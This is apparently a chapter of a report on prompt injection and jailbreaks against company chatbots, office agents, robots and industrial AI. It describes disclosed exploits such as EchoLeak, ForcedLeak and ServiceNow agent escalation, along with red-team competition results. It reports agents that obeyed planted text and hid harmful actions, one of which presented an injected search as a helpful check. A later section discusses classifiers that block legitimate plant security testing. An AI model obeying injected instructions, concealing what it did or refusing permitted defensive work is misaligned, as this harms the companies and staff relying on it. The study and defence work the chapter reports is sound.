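The closest business equivalent of a consumer jailbreak is a customer misusing a company's public chatbot. In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-based sales assistant on its website. A visitor, Chris Bakke, told it to agree with whatever customers said and to call every reply legally binding. He then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the bot accepted. The dealer took the bot offline and did not sell him the car.

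A month later, Ashley Beauchamp tried to trace a missing parcel through the delivery company DPD's chatbot. The bot could not help him or put him through to a person, so he started playing with it and got it to swear and write a poem about how bad the company was. His screenshots spread quickly on social media. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the service.

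Bakke's messages were a direct prompt injection, while Beauchamp's getting a bot to swear was closer to a jailbreak. Both incidents embarrassed the companies but did little other harm, because the customers got only text from the bots. If a bot could issue refunds or look up other people's orders, the same customers could do serious damage.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that typing an override into the chat now rarely works on its best models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI uses to attack its own products. Attacks hidden in material an agent was processing succeeded more often, 3.77% of the time on average. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a similar gap for a later model, which withstood 99.99%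 of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones.

The direct and indirect tests used different attacks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. One likely reason for the gap is that agents often have to act on what they read. A coding assistant asked to install a program must follow the installation guide, so it can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document.

### How an indirect injection works

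An indirect injection takes five steps. Against the pump maker's maintenance assistant, they might go like this:

1. An outsider plants the text. He emails the company something that looks like a supplier's notice but also contains an instruction for the assistant.
2. The assistant's software retrieves it. A technician asks when a seal is due for replacement, and the software adds the email to the model's input because it mentions that seal.
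3. The model follows the planted instruction as if the technician or the IT department had given it.
4. The model writes a command for one of its tools, and the software runs it with the access that the company has given the assistant.
5. The company suffers the result. A draft work order might name the wrong pump, or, if the assistant could send email, a customer list might leave the building.

The attack fails if any one step fails, so a company can sometimes repair the flaw without making the model itself more resistant.

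The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, threatening every agent that summarises a copy. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) adds that an attack may succeed without any request from the user, as could happen with an agent that sorts incoming mail automatically.

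To steal data, an attacker also needs a way to get it out. An email tool is an obvious route, but a chat window that shows pictures can also work, because it fetches each picture from a web address, which can contain text. If the model puts confidential details in a picture address on the attacker's site, the user's browser sends those details to the attacker when it tries to load the picture. Two of the following three cases depended on this method.

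### Three cases in office software

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security made public in June 2025. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal company documents, and the model put confidential text from those documents into the address of a picture. The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the email.

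Microsoft had several protections against this, and the researchers found a gap in each. Copilot had a filter for injected instructions, but they got past it by wording the email as advice to its human reader. Copilot also removed links to outside sites, but missed some ways of writing them. The browser would load pictures only from approved addresses, but one of Microsoft's own approved services could pass the request on to an outside site. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said the flaw had not affected any customer.

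Noma Security published details of ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, in September 2025. Many companies' website contact forms create records of potential customers in Salesforce. The researchers put instructions in the form's description box. When an employee asked the agent to deal with the new enquiry, it also collected details of other potential customers and sent them out in the web address of an image.

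Salesforce allowed images only from a list of trusted sites, but one domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for about five dollars. Salesforce has since recovered the domain, and on 8 September 2025 it began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output.

This repair blocked the route by which data left but did not stop an agent from following text in a customer record. Reco, a security vendor, later tested an Agentforce agent that ran on Anthropic's Fable. Reco planted a fake internal note in a sales record, with an instruction to look up an unrelated company's deals. The system prompt told the model to treat such fields as data and never follow instructions in them, but the agent ran the search anyway. It described the search to the user as a helpful check that they weren't interfering with an existing deal. This is a single example from a company that sells security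 products, but it shows that a successful injection can look like ordinary assistance.

AppOmni described the third case in November 2025. It involved ServiceNow, whose software many large companies use to handle internal requests. ServiceNow's AI agents can find one another and hand over tasks. AppOmni's researchers used an account with few permissions to plant text in a record. When an employee with more access asked a fairly harmless agent to work on that record, the planted text got the agent to enlist a more powerful one. The second agent acted with the employee's permissions, so it could read and change records the attacker was not allowed to access. ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was switched on at the time.

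ServiceNow regarded its agents' ability to enlist one another as intended behaviour and clarified its documentation, which left most of the repair to its customers. AppOmni advised them to require a person's approval before powerful agents act, to put agents with different duties in separate groups, and to watch for unusual behaviour. A customer who kept the default settings and didn't read the advice would have remained exposed.

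In all three cases, researchers found the flaw and told the supplier before publishing, so the cases are evidence of what an attacker could have done, not of actual thefts.

### Injections on the open web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for real attackers on the public web. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injections. Most matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection, so the researchers had a model judge whether each suspicious passage was out of place on its page, then checked the results by hand.

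Most of the genuine injections were fairly harmless. Some were pranks, such as hidden text that changed an assistant's tone. Some website owners wanted AI summaries to include particular facts or to recommend their business over its competitors. Others wanted to keep AI agents away, and at least one tried to trap them on a page that never finishes loading.

A small number of injections tried to steal data or delete files on a user's computer. Google considered them crude and found no sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but from a low starting point.

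The archive leaves out most social media and any page behind a login, and a search for known phrases misses new ones. The injections in the three office cases entered through emails, contact forms and internal records, which the archive also leaves out. Google's search therefore provides good evidence about websites but little about attacks aimed at particular companies.

More recent reports describe attackers who want money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents pay in cryptocurrency. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools for such attacks. Google had expected this because agents that can do more are more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper.

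*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a website's owners and contributors can plant such text, as well as criminals. If Google's sample is typical, a company whose assistant reads the web will therefore meet far more injections meant to win its business than injections meant to steal its data. An assistant that chooses a supplier because of hidden text on the supplier's website has still failed the company.

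### The two attacks compared

The table compares a jailbreak of a public chatbot with an indirect injection against a company's assistant.

| | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | the user | an outsider, or an insider with less access than the victim |
| Who is harmed | mostly other people, and the developer's reputation | the company, its staff and its customers |
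| Does the text look harmful? | usually, unless the attacker disguises it | often not |
| How many tries | many, with a reply to each, until the developer closes the account | often one per victim, with no reply, but against many victims at once |
| What success yields | forbidden information or other text | stolen data, or an action with the victim's permissions |
| Who can repair it | mainly the model developer | the developer, the software supplier and the deployer, each in part |

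Injections are hard to recognise because the text itself is harmless. A request to forward last month's messages to an address is proper if it comes from the user but an attack if it comes from a stranger's email, so a filter needs information about who wrote the text and what the user wanted. In jailbreaking, by contrast, a request for help with a nerve agent is suspicious whoever sends it.

Jailbreakers can refine an attack over many tries because they see each reply and can adjust the next message. A stranger who emails a company's assistant usually can't tell whether it read the email, and repeated failures may alert someone. But the stranger can often subscribe to the same product, test different wordings on their own account, and send the email only once it works there. The developer's account limits then apply to the testing, while the company's security staff see only the final email.

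### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The largest published test of indirect injection is a competition that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, ran in late 2025 with several developers and the British and US government testing institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts.

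The organisers wrote 18 scenarios for agents that use tools such as email or home controls, 15 for agents that write software, and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary task, and the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read next. In one example, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant had to write text in a marketing email that would make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

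An attack usually succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply hid that anything was wrong. Software checked the action, and another model judged the reply. The organisers added the second condition because most users read an agent's reply but not the long record of what it did.

Some attacks succeeded against every model. The success rate was 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Participants found at least one working attack on Gemini in all 37 scenarios included in the results, and on Opus in 13. Overall, attacks succeeded most often against agents that use tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operate a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

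More capable models were only slightly more resistant. The correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, the science test, was −0.31, which could easily have arisen by chance with so few models (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability, much as Davies found for jailbreaks. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, the US institute that took part, suggests that companies could use such comparisons when choosing a model.

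The organisers also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks in this set that had worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would therefore do best to develop the attack on the most resistant model available.

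Successful attacks didn't always work again when rerun on the same model, but they did at least half the time for the Claude and GPT models. An attacker who practices on a test account may need hundreds of tries to find a working text, but each later use of it has a much better chance of success than the 0.5% average suggests. However, the reruns repeated the whole scenario exactly, and a real inbox would differ from the test account.

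One family of attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. It presented the whole task as a simulation that the injected text controlled, which is very similar to the persona jailbreaks of 2023. One participant wrote all 63 examples. The technique with the highest average success rate, 4.3%, imitated the model's reasoning. That fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that a passage's style can outweigh the tags that label its source.

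#### How far to trust the figures

The participants could see the conversation that preceded their text and knew exactly which action to aim for, down to the details of the command. A real attacker would have to discover or guess all of this. The organisers also asked suppliers to turn off any extra filters, and switched off reasoning for most of the models that had it. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injected text.

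The published figures understate the risk to a company in two ways. They count every attempt, including clumsy ones by beginners. They also count an attack as a failure if the agent took the harmful action but revealed it in its reply, although concealment makes little difference to a company once the agent has sent a file. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. Opus concealed only about a quarter of its harmful actions, so it must have taken them in about 2% of attempts, four times its published rate.

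A separate Gray Swan test shows how much the choice of attacks matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single "very strong" attack succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time. At least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, that last figure would have been 99%. The model must therefore have resisted some attacks very consistently, so a company is better protected against repeated attempts than the single-attempt rate implies.

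Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition and commented on its design. Staff of OpenAI and Meta are also among the co-authors. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which would have made it difficult to favour one, and each model had a similar number of attackers, so the order of the models is probably sound. The exact rates depend too much on the competition's rules to apply to any particular company.

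### Later rounds and newer models

Gray Swan held five more rounds of the competition between early 2026 and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) by Reflection, an American developer of open models. The prizes have grown, and the version launched in October offers $300,000, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Reflection is co-sponsoring a three-week bounty on injections against finished agent products, which should be more realistic targets than models with their filters turned off.

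Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from the early 2026 rounds because they worked on several models, and these became a fixed test with 37 scenarios. Anthropic reported the results for its newer models in September. When the attacker had 15 tries, most of the other developers' models in the comparison failed between 24% and 53% of the time, and the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time.

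Anthropic also used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran 200 attempts per scenario against newer ones. The table gives both sets of results, with the models' reasoning switched on. The last column shows results with Anthropic's detector for injected instructions added, which checks what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

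| Model | Fixed attacks, 1 try | Fixed attacks, 15 tries | Shade, per attempt | Shade, scenarios beaten (of 40) | Same, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.3% | 31 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 9.7% | 31 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 2.7% | 27 | 11 |

Fable 5.1 did best against the fixed attacks but hardly better than its predecessor against Shade. Nasr and colleagues had found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks in 2025. Sonnet 5, a less capable model, did far better against Shade, which beat it in only seven scenarios without the detector. The test was unusually easy for Shade, as Anthropic notes, because Shade had trained on the test scenarios and nobody stopped it after repeated failures.

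The fixed test's results for Fable 5.1 also include answers from Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety classifiers diverted 23% of the runs, including about half of the coding runs, to that model. Attacks succeeded about as often whichever model answered. Most of the attacks that still succeeded were against agents that operate a screen, where attackers given 15 tries succeeded 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0% for other tools.

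Changes to a test can also make a model look better or worse. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 fails 2.0% of the time after 15 tries on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September report gives 4.8% for the same model. By then, nine scenarios and 670 attacks had been added, and Gray Swan had begun testing with the safety classifiers switched on. The Decoder's article also reports that no attack worked on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's own protections. The word "solved" in its title goes too far, since Gavish, who works on security at Google, says that nobody solves this problem once and leaves it behind.

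Reflection's tests of open models used one fixed attack, a message in a tool's output that posed as the user. It worked on Reflection's own model, Beam, 3.1% of the time in one set of tasks and 3.6% in another. The rate was close to zero for several Chinese models and above 40% for an American one, Inkling 1T. Adding a short instruction to treat tool output as data cut Beam's rates to 0.3% and zero, and Inkling's to 1.1% and 4.6%. Reco's agent had similar instructions and still followed the planted note. The instruction evidently helps against a crude attack, but Reflection warns that its results do not apply to attackers who adapt.

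### Tests by security vendors

Companies that sell protection for AI systems have built tests around office work, and they report much higher failure rates. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* adds attacks to long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attacks are based on ones the company's researchers have found, and the attacker's aims include stealing data and installing ransomware. Across 22 models, attack success rates ranged from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5. The rate was 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2.

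Four of the open models that Reflection tested also appear in PromptArmor's ranking, with very different results. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Reflection, first set of tasks | Reflection, second set | PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.6 | 0.4 | 30.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 31.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Beam | 3.1 | 3.6 | 72.9 |

Some of the difference comes from the software around the model and the length of the tasks, but the choice of attacks probably matters most. Reflection used one well-known message, which developers have had years to train against. PromptArmor chose attacks that work on current models, and advertises its test as the only one it knows of that has beaten Gemini 4 Carbon. A company that saw only Reflection's figures might conclude that Kimi K3 was immune.

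PromptArmor sells assessments of AI risk, so it has an interest in alarming results. A test designed to beat every model also can't show how often a real company would face such attacks. The margins of error, about four percentage points either way for Fable 5.2, are too wide to rank the best few models with confidence. But the gap between 2.4% and 91.4% is far too large to be chance, and a buyer could reasonably use the test to rule out the weakest models.

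Other vendors found high rates too. Dingeto and Leeney (2026) work for StackOne, a company that connects agents to business software. They tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 215 scenarios covering 24 services, such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. Without added protection, attacks succeeded between 32% and 81% of the time. The scenarios were deliberately subtle and left it unclear what the user had authorised, which may explain part of the gap between these rates and the developers' own. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026), written for the security vendor Alice, found that all eight models it tested failed in most of 147 office scenarios.

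The vendors and the developers agree that none of these tests has found a way to make every model safe from injection. They disagree about how often a good model will fail, which depends mostly on how hard the attacker works. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts to attack one AI assistant failed. He accepts that developers' training has made injections much harder, but still advises against using a model where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 6,000 failures would still be consistent with a success rate of one in 2,000, and an attacker with a better method might succeed far more often.

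## What changes when the model is connected to machinery?

A deceived model that controls machinery can injure people or wreck equipment, and one that only gives advice can do the same if staff follow that advice. Stopping machinery isn't always safe, so a refusal or a false alarm can also cause harm. Researchers have made robots carry out dangerous commands in laboratories, but most tests closer to industry have used simulations, photographs or invented documents. Many plants have separate safety systems and divided networks, which can limit the damage even when a model is completely deceived.

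### How much authority the model has

Most of the AI inside plant equipment is not a language model. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies, sorts uses of AI by the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing industrial networks into levels. At levels 0 to 3, which run from sensors and motors up to the systems that supervise a whole site, companies typically use predictive models, for example to spot early signs of a fault. If such a model takes only numbers as input, nobody can inject text into it, although false readings could still make its predictions wrong. Language models usually run at levels 4 and 5, the business network, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

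The guidance describes typical uses without naming plants, and much of the detail comes from research projects. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) mentions studies in which GPT-4o compared suppliers' offers and other models drafted maintenance plans from past records. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites systems that write programs for industrial controllers. In all of these, the model produces text that somebody can check before using it. The Go2, a robot dog that the Chinese company Unitree has sold since 2023, gives its model far more authority because the robot runs the code that the model writes.

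| Use | What the model produces | Who or what acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, drafting work orders | advice or a document | a technician |
| Summarising alarms | a short account of what is wrong | an operator |
| Writing controller code | a program | an engineer, who should test it before loading it |
| Planning for a robot | a list of steps | the robot's control software |
| Issuing commands | a movement or a new setting | the machine, immediately |

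### How a plant differs from an office

A failure at a plant can cause an injury or a chemical spill that can't be undone, whereas an office can often restore a deleted record from a backup. If an office assistant behaves suspiciously, the IT department can switch it off and investigate, but switching off a system that runs a cooling pump could cause an accident. CISA warns that even false alarms can lead to unnecessary downtime and distract operators, who may then make mistakes.

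Plant equipment may stay in use for decades, and its owner may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install a security update. A chatbot developer can retrain a classifier within days of learning about a jailbreak, but that doesn't fix an old controller that accepts commands from anyone on its network. Frequent model updates also cause problems, because the plant has to check that each new version still works safely with its equipment.

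Timing also matters more. A controller reads its sensors, runs its program and sends commands in a continuous loop, often many times a second. A language model may need several seconds to answer, and an additional safety check or a slow internet connection makes the wait longer. A refusal in a chat window usually changes nothing, but stopping a robot while it holds a heavy load, or a controller halfway through heating a tank, may be dangerous.

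### Jailbroken robots

The best-known experiments on jailbreaking robots date from 2024. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, adapted PAIR, the attack in which one model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. Their version, RoboPAIR, gives the attacking model a description of the robot's functions and checks that the resulting plan would run on that robot. They tested it on three systems with different levels of access:

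- Nvidia's Dolphins is a self-driving model with downloadable weights, so the attackers had full access. It wrote driving plans for short videos but did not control a car.
- The Clearpath Jackal is a small wheeled robot, which the researchers used with a GPT-4o planner. The attackers knew its design and system prompt but could not change its lower-level controls.
- The attackers could reach the Go2's model, apparently GPT-3.5, only by voice. They first got it to reveal its system prompt, then used this to develop the attack on a computer.

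The researchers tried seven harmful tasks on each system, five times each. The tasks for the two robots included colliding with a person and blocking an emergency exit. RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts on every system, whereas plain requests worked five times on Dolphins, once on the Jackal and three times on the Go2. The Go2 physically carried out the actions.

A much simpler attack worked almost as well. The researchers asked for the same actions but left out most of the details that made them harmful, and the three systems complied in 32 to 35 of the 35 attempts. Walking forward is harmless unless somebody is in the way, so a model can't judge the request from its wording alone. This makes refusal training less useful for robots than for chatbots.

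The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) objects that such attacks need a lot of computation and significant access to the target. The objection about computation seems weak, since RoboPAIR used at most ten rounds per attack. Access is a bigger obstacle, because the attacker has to be able to give the robot orders. In a factory, that attacker would usually be an employee or an intruder.

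Some of the same researchers later developed a defence called RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025). It uses a second language model that never receives the user's messages. This model combines general rules, such as not harming anyone, with a map of the robot's surroundings to produce exact conditions, such as not entering the area where a person is standing. Conventional software then checks the planned actions against these conditions and overrides any plan that breaks them.

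In simulation, RoboGuard cut RoboPAIR's success rate from 92.3% to 2.3%. The rate rose only to 5.2% when attackers could see RoboGuard's internal state and adapt to it. On a real Jackal robot, the success rate fell from 100% to zero in 35 attempts, and the robot still completed all ten harmless tasks. Zero successes in 35 independent attempts would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 8%, so the simulations are the better guide to how often RoboGuard fails.

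The software is mathematically guaranteed to enforce the conditions it receives, but the second model may omit one, for instance by not recognising that a hammer can be a weapon. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, and an attacker who can't give the robot orders may still be able to mislead it about what is in front of it.

### Signs and notes

A robot that uses a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, can read any writing its camera sees. An outsider can therefore attempt an indirect prompt injection with a piece of paper. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used software to choose the wording and appearance of misleading signs, then tried them on a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle blocking its way. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly chose to drive on in 4% of cases. With a sign, it did so in 88% to 93% of cases, depending on where the sign was.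 For InternVL, an open model, the rate rose from 17% without a sign to 42% to 54% with one.

The researchers took the photographs with a real robot and printed the signs, but they counted the model's decisions rather than collisions. In one case, GPT-4o generated a warning that the vehicle could crash if it moved forward, then instructed it to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe. In a separate simulation of an emergency drone landing, a sign diverted the drone to an unsafe roof in 92% of runs.

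Ordinary notes can work without such careful design. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, put 20 different notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. They gave photographs of the table to three models and asked for a plan, but the arm never moved. The notes achieved the attacker's goal in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with the open model Qwen3-VL-32B.

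The models almost always mentioned the note in their reasoning when an attack succeeded, so the researchers could split the success rate into two parts:

success rate ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model obeys, given that it mentions the note)

GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of trials and followed it in 76.7% of those, so it did both in 27% of all trials. Gemini mentioned the note more often, in 52.1% of trials, but followed it in only 56.4% of those. Qwen had the lowest rate on both measures. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by making a model less likely to follow such text, without reducing its ability to perceive its surroundings.

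Notes that looked like simple labels never worked. Notes presented as coming from the system, an operator or a safety authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the researchers worded the robot's task. This is a problem in factories, where people and robots are supposed to obey genuine safety notices.

Telling the models to ignore any instructions in the picture cut the attack's success rate to 6.7% for GPT-4o and 0.3% for Gemini. Covering all text in the picture beforehand cut it to zero for all three models. But a warehouse robot that can't read labels may pick up the wrong drum of chemicals, so covering text would suit only some jobs.

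Other results are further from real equipment. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists some attacks that researchers tested on physical robots, but also prompt injections against navigation agents that they tested only in simulation. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) covers injections against teams of robots in a simulator that does not model fire, injury or damage. Such tests can show that a model obeyed an attacker, but not what the physical consequences would have been.

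### False alarms that stop the robot

An attacker can halt production without making a robot do anything forbidden. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, added short false warnings to a simulated household robot's microphone input. They tested four models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. With the five most effective warnings and no defence, the robot stopped in 68% of trials on average. Two different warnings usually worked better than the same one repeated, apparently because the models treated them as independent evidence of an emergency.

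The researchers then tried system prompts meant to prevent this. Telling the models to treat everything they heard as unreliable cut the average to 12%, but also reduced their measured response to genuine hazards to below 7%. With Qwen3-VL, stops fell from 84% to 10%, but the warnings still disrupted its work in 98% of trials. In most of those trials, it kept acknowledging the warning instead of doing its task.

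No wording of the system prompt solved the problem, because a false warning can be identical to a true one. The model would need other evidence, such as the motor's actual temperature. Steinberg and Gal recommend protections outside the model, including checks on who is speaking and hardware interlocks, which physically prevent a machine from running in unsafe conditions. The robot was simulated and its tasks were household ones, so the percentages may not apply to factories, but a model there would have the same difficulty telling true warnings from false ones by their words alone.

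### False data in industrial documents

The pump maker's maintenance assistant has no access to the controllers on the factory floor, but a technician may still carry out whatever work orders it writes. Watson and colleagues tested this kind of use by having five models produce industrial documents, including work orders, chemical hazard summaries and quality reports, from source material. They had also generated the source material with models, then corrected it by hand. They placed malicious instructions either in the source document or at the end of the prompt.

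The injections succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. Three small open models, with rates between 84% and 90%, raised the average considerably. The rate was 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which the paper calls version 4.6 in one place and version 5 in another. Injections in the source document, the more likely route for an outside supplier, worked 57.0% of the time across all models.

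Claude almost never followed instructions to ignore its task or change the document's format, but it accepted false data in 45% of trials, a serious weakness that its average obscures. GPT-4o accepted false data every time. Across all five models, the models accepted false data in 97% of trials on maintenance work orders, a higher rate than on any other task.

Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction looks like an ordinary correction. A supplier may have a good reason to say that an earlier figure was wrong, and nothing in the sentence shows whether the claim is true. They recommend comparing the data with several sources. In the pump maker's case, software could compare a new service interval with the approved manual and hold the work order if the two disagree. That would also catch a supplier's typing error, which no detector of malicious instructions would find.

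These tests used no plant equipment, and software scored success by checking the output for expected text. They did not measure whether a technician would have noticed the false figure. An experienced technician might well question a work order that doubled the time between seal replacements, but would be less likely to notice a change of a few weeks.

Summaries carry a similar risk. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) examines models that summarise computer security logs. An outsider can get text into those logs by sending traffic to a public server, and that text may make the model describe an attack as harmless or leave it out. Plant alarms are only loosely comparable, since most of their text comes from the plant's own equipment. But if a summary also draws on suppliers' messages or remote maintenance notes, an outsider may be able to influence which alarm an operator looks at first.

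All of these results come from experiments outside working plants. They show that the attacks are possible, but not how often plants face them or how much damage they cause.

### When a safeguard blocks the plant's own engineers

Safeguards designed for the public can also obstruct the people who protect a plant. Fable 5's classifiers, for example, are meant to block security assessments of industrial control systems. Under Anthropic's published policy, the block covers controllers, operators' screens and safety systems, as well as misuse of the protocols they use to communicate.

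The policy therefore allows an engineer at the pump maker to ask Fable 5 for help configuring a firewall or planning for a disaster. The model should refuse to help test whether somebody on the network could take over a controller. CISA recommends regular security audits and offensive testing of AI systems in plants, and the policy probably forbids using the model for some of that work.

Anthropic has a good reason for caution. In tests by Zhou and colleagues on real controllers connected to simulated processes, models acting as attackers caused a sustained harmful condition in 31% of 240 runs. But blocking everyone can also keep plants from finding and fixing their own weaknesses. Criminals may use a less restricted model, while a company that follows the rules may have no approved alternative.

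Vetted access is the obvious remedy, and Anthropic already offers forms of it for Mythos 5 and for some life scientists. For industrial work, a developer could check who the customer is, ask for evidence that the customer owns the equipment or has permission to test it, and keep records of how the customer uses the model. The developer could then relax the classifier only for that customer.

Vetted access would probably work best for large operators with their own security teams. A small water utility may rely on a contractor who serves dozens of sites and would need permission from each. Vetting also takes time, so a company that applies during an attack may get access too late. Anyone who steals a vetted account gets the same freedom as its owner, so the developer still has to watch for misuse.

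### Network zones and independent safety systems

CISA and its partners published their voluntary guidance on 3 December 2025. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. It mentions prompt injection as one risk among many, and most of its advice would apply equally to a model that makes mistakes without being attacked. Its firmest statement about safety is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

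CISA recommends that the plant push data out to the model, preferably over a one-way connection, instead of letting the model connect to the plant's network. This limits what the model can reach. If the pump maker wanted its assistant to use vibration readings, the factory could send a copy to the business network every hour. A malicious email could still corrupt the assistant's advice, but the assistant would have no way to change a controller's settings.

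People can still carry a model's mistakes across that boundary, as when a technician follows a false work order or an engineer loads faulty code. CISA therefore advises companies to test AI systems away from production equipment first, and to train staff to check a model's output against other sensors or their own senses. It also wants a person involved wherever AI actively controls equipment, but warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Robots that constantly defer to people can also overwhelm them and add delays, according to *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026).

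An independent safety system does not depend on anyone noticing in time. A boiler, for example, may have a separate pressure sensor and controller that cut off the fuel at a fixed limit, whatever the main control system is doing. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of making a model request a dangerous pressure, and the safety system fails to act one time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the chance that both happen is

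0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

The calculation no longer holds if the model can switch the safety system off. Robey and colleagues found that the model in the Go2 robot could disable the robot's obstacle avoidance. Even if the model can't reach the safety system, attackers may find another way in. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant, with no language model involved.

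A pressure limit also protects only against too much pressure. It would not stop a technician from opening the wrong pump, and a false reading could make it shut down a boiler that is working normally. The plant therefore needs a way to keep running without the model. CISA recommends being able to return to conventional automation or manual control. It also recommends asking suppliers whether their AI features can run without an internet connection and whether the operator can turn them off. A plant with such a fallback could also have kept working when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, if its operators had kept up the skills to run the equipment themselves.

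## Which consumer defences carry over to industrial deployments?

Red-teaming is the only public chatbot defence that transfers more or less unchanged to a company's own assistants and agents. Content classifiers, training on attacks, bug bounties, reviews of stored conversations and fast repair can transfer too, but they need adapting. Refusal training and account bans still work against a user who misbehaves, but do little against an outsider who plants instructions in an email.

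### A test for transfer

A defence carries over only if what it relies on still holds in the new setting. Most consumer defences rely on at least one of four conditions:

- Harm shows in the text. A request for help with a nerve agent looks dangerous, so a classifier can learn to recognise it. An email that changes a pump's service interval looks the same whether the new figure is true or false.
- The attacker is the account holder. At the pump maker, the account belongs to a technician, and the attacker is whoever sent the email.
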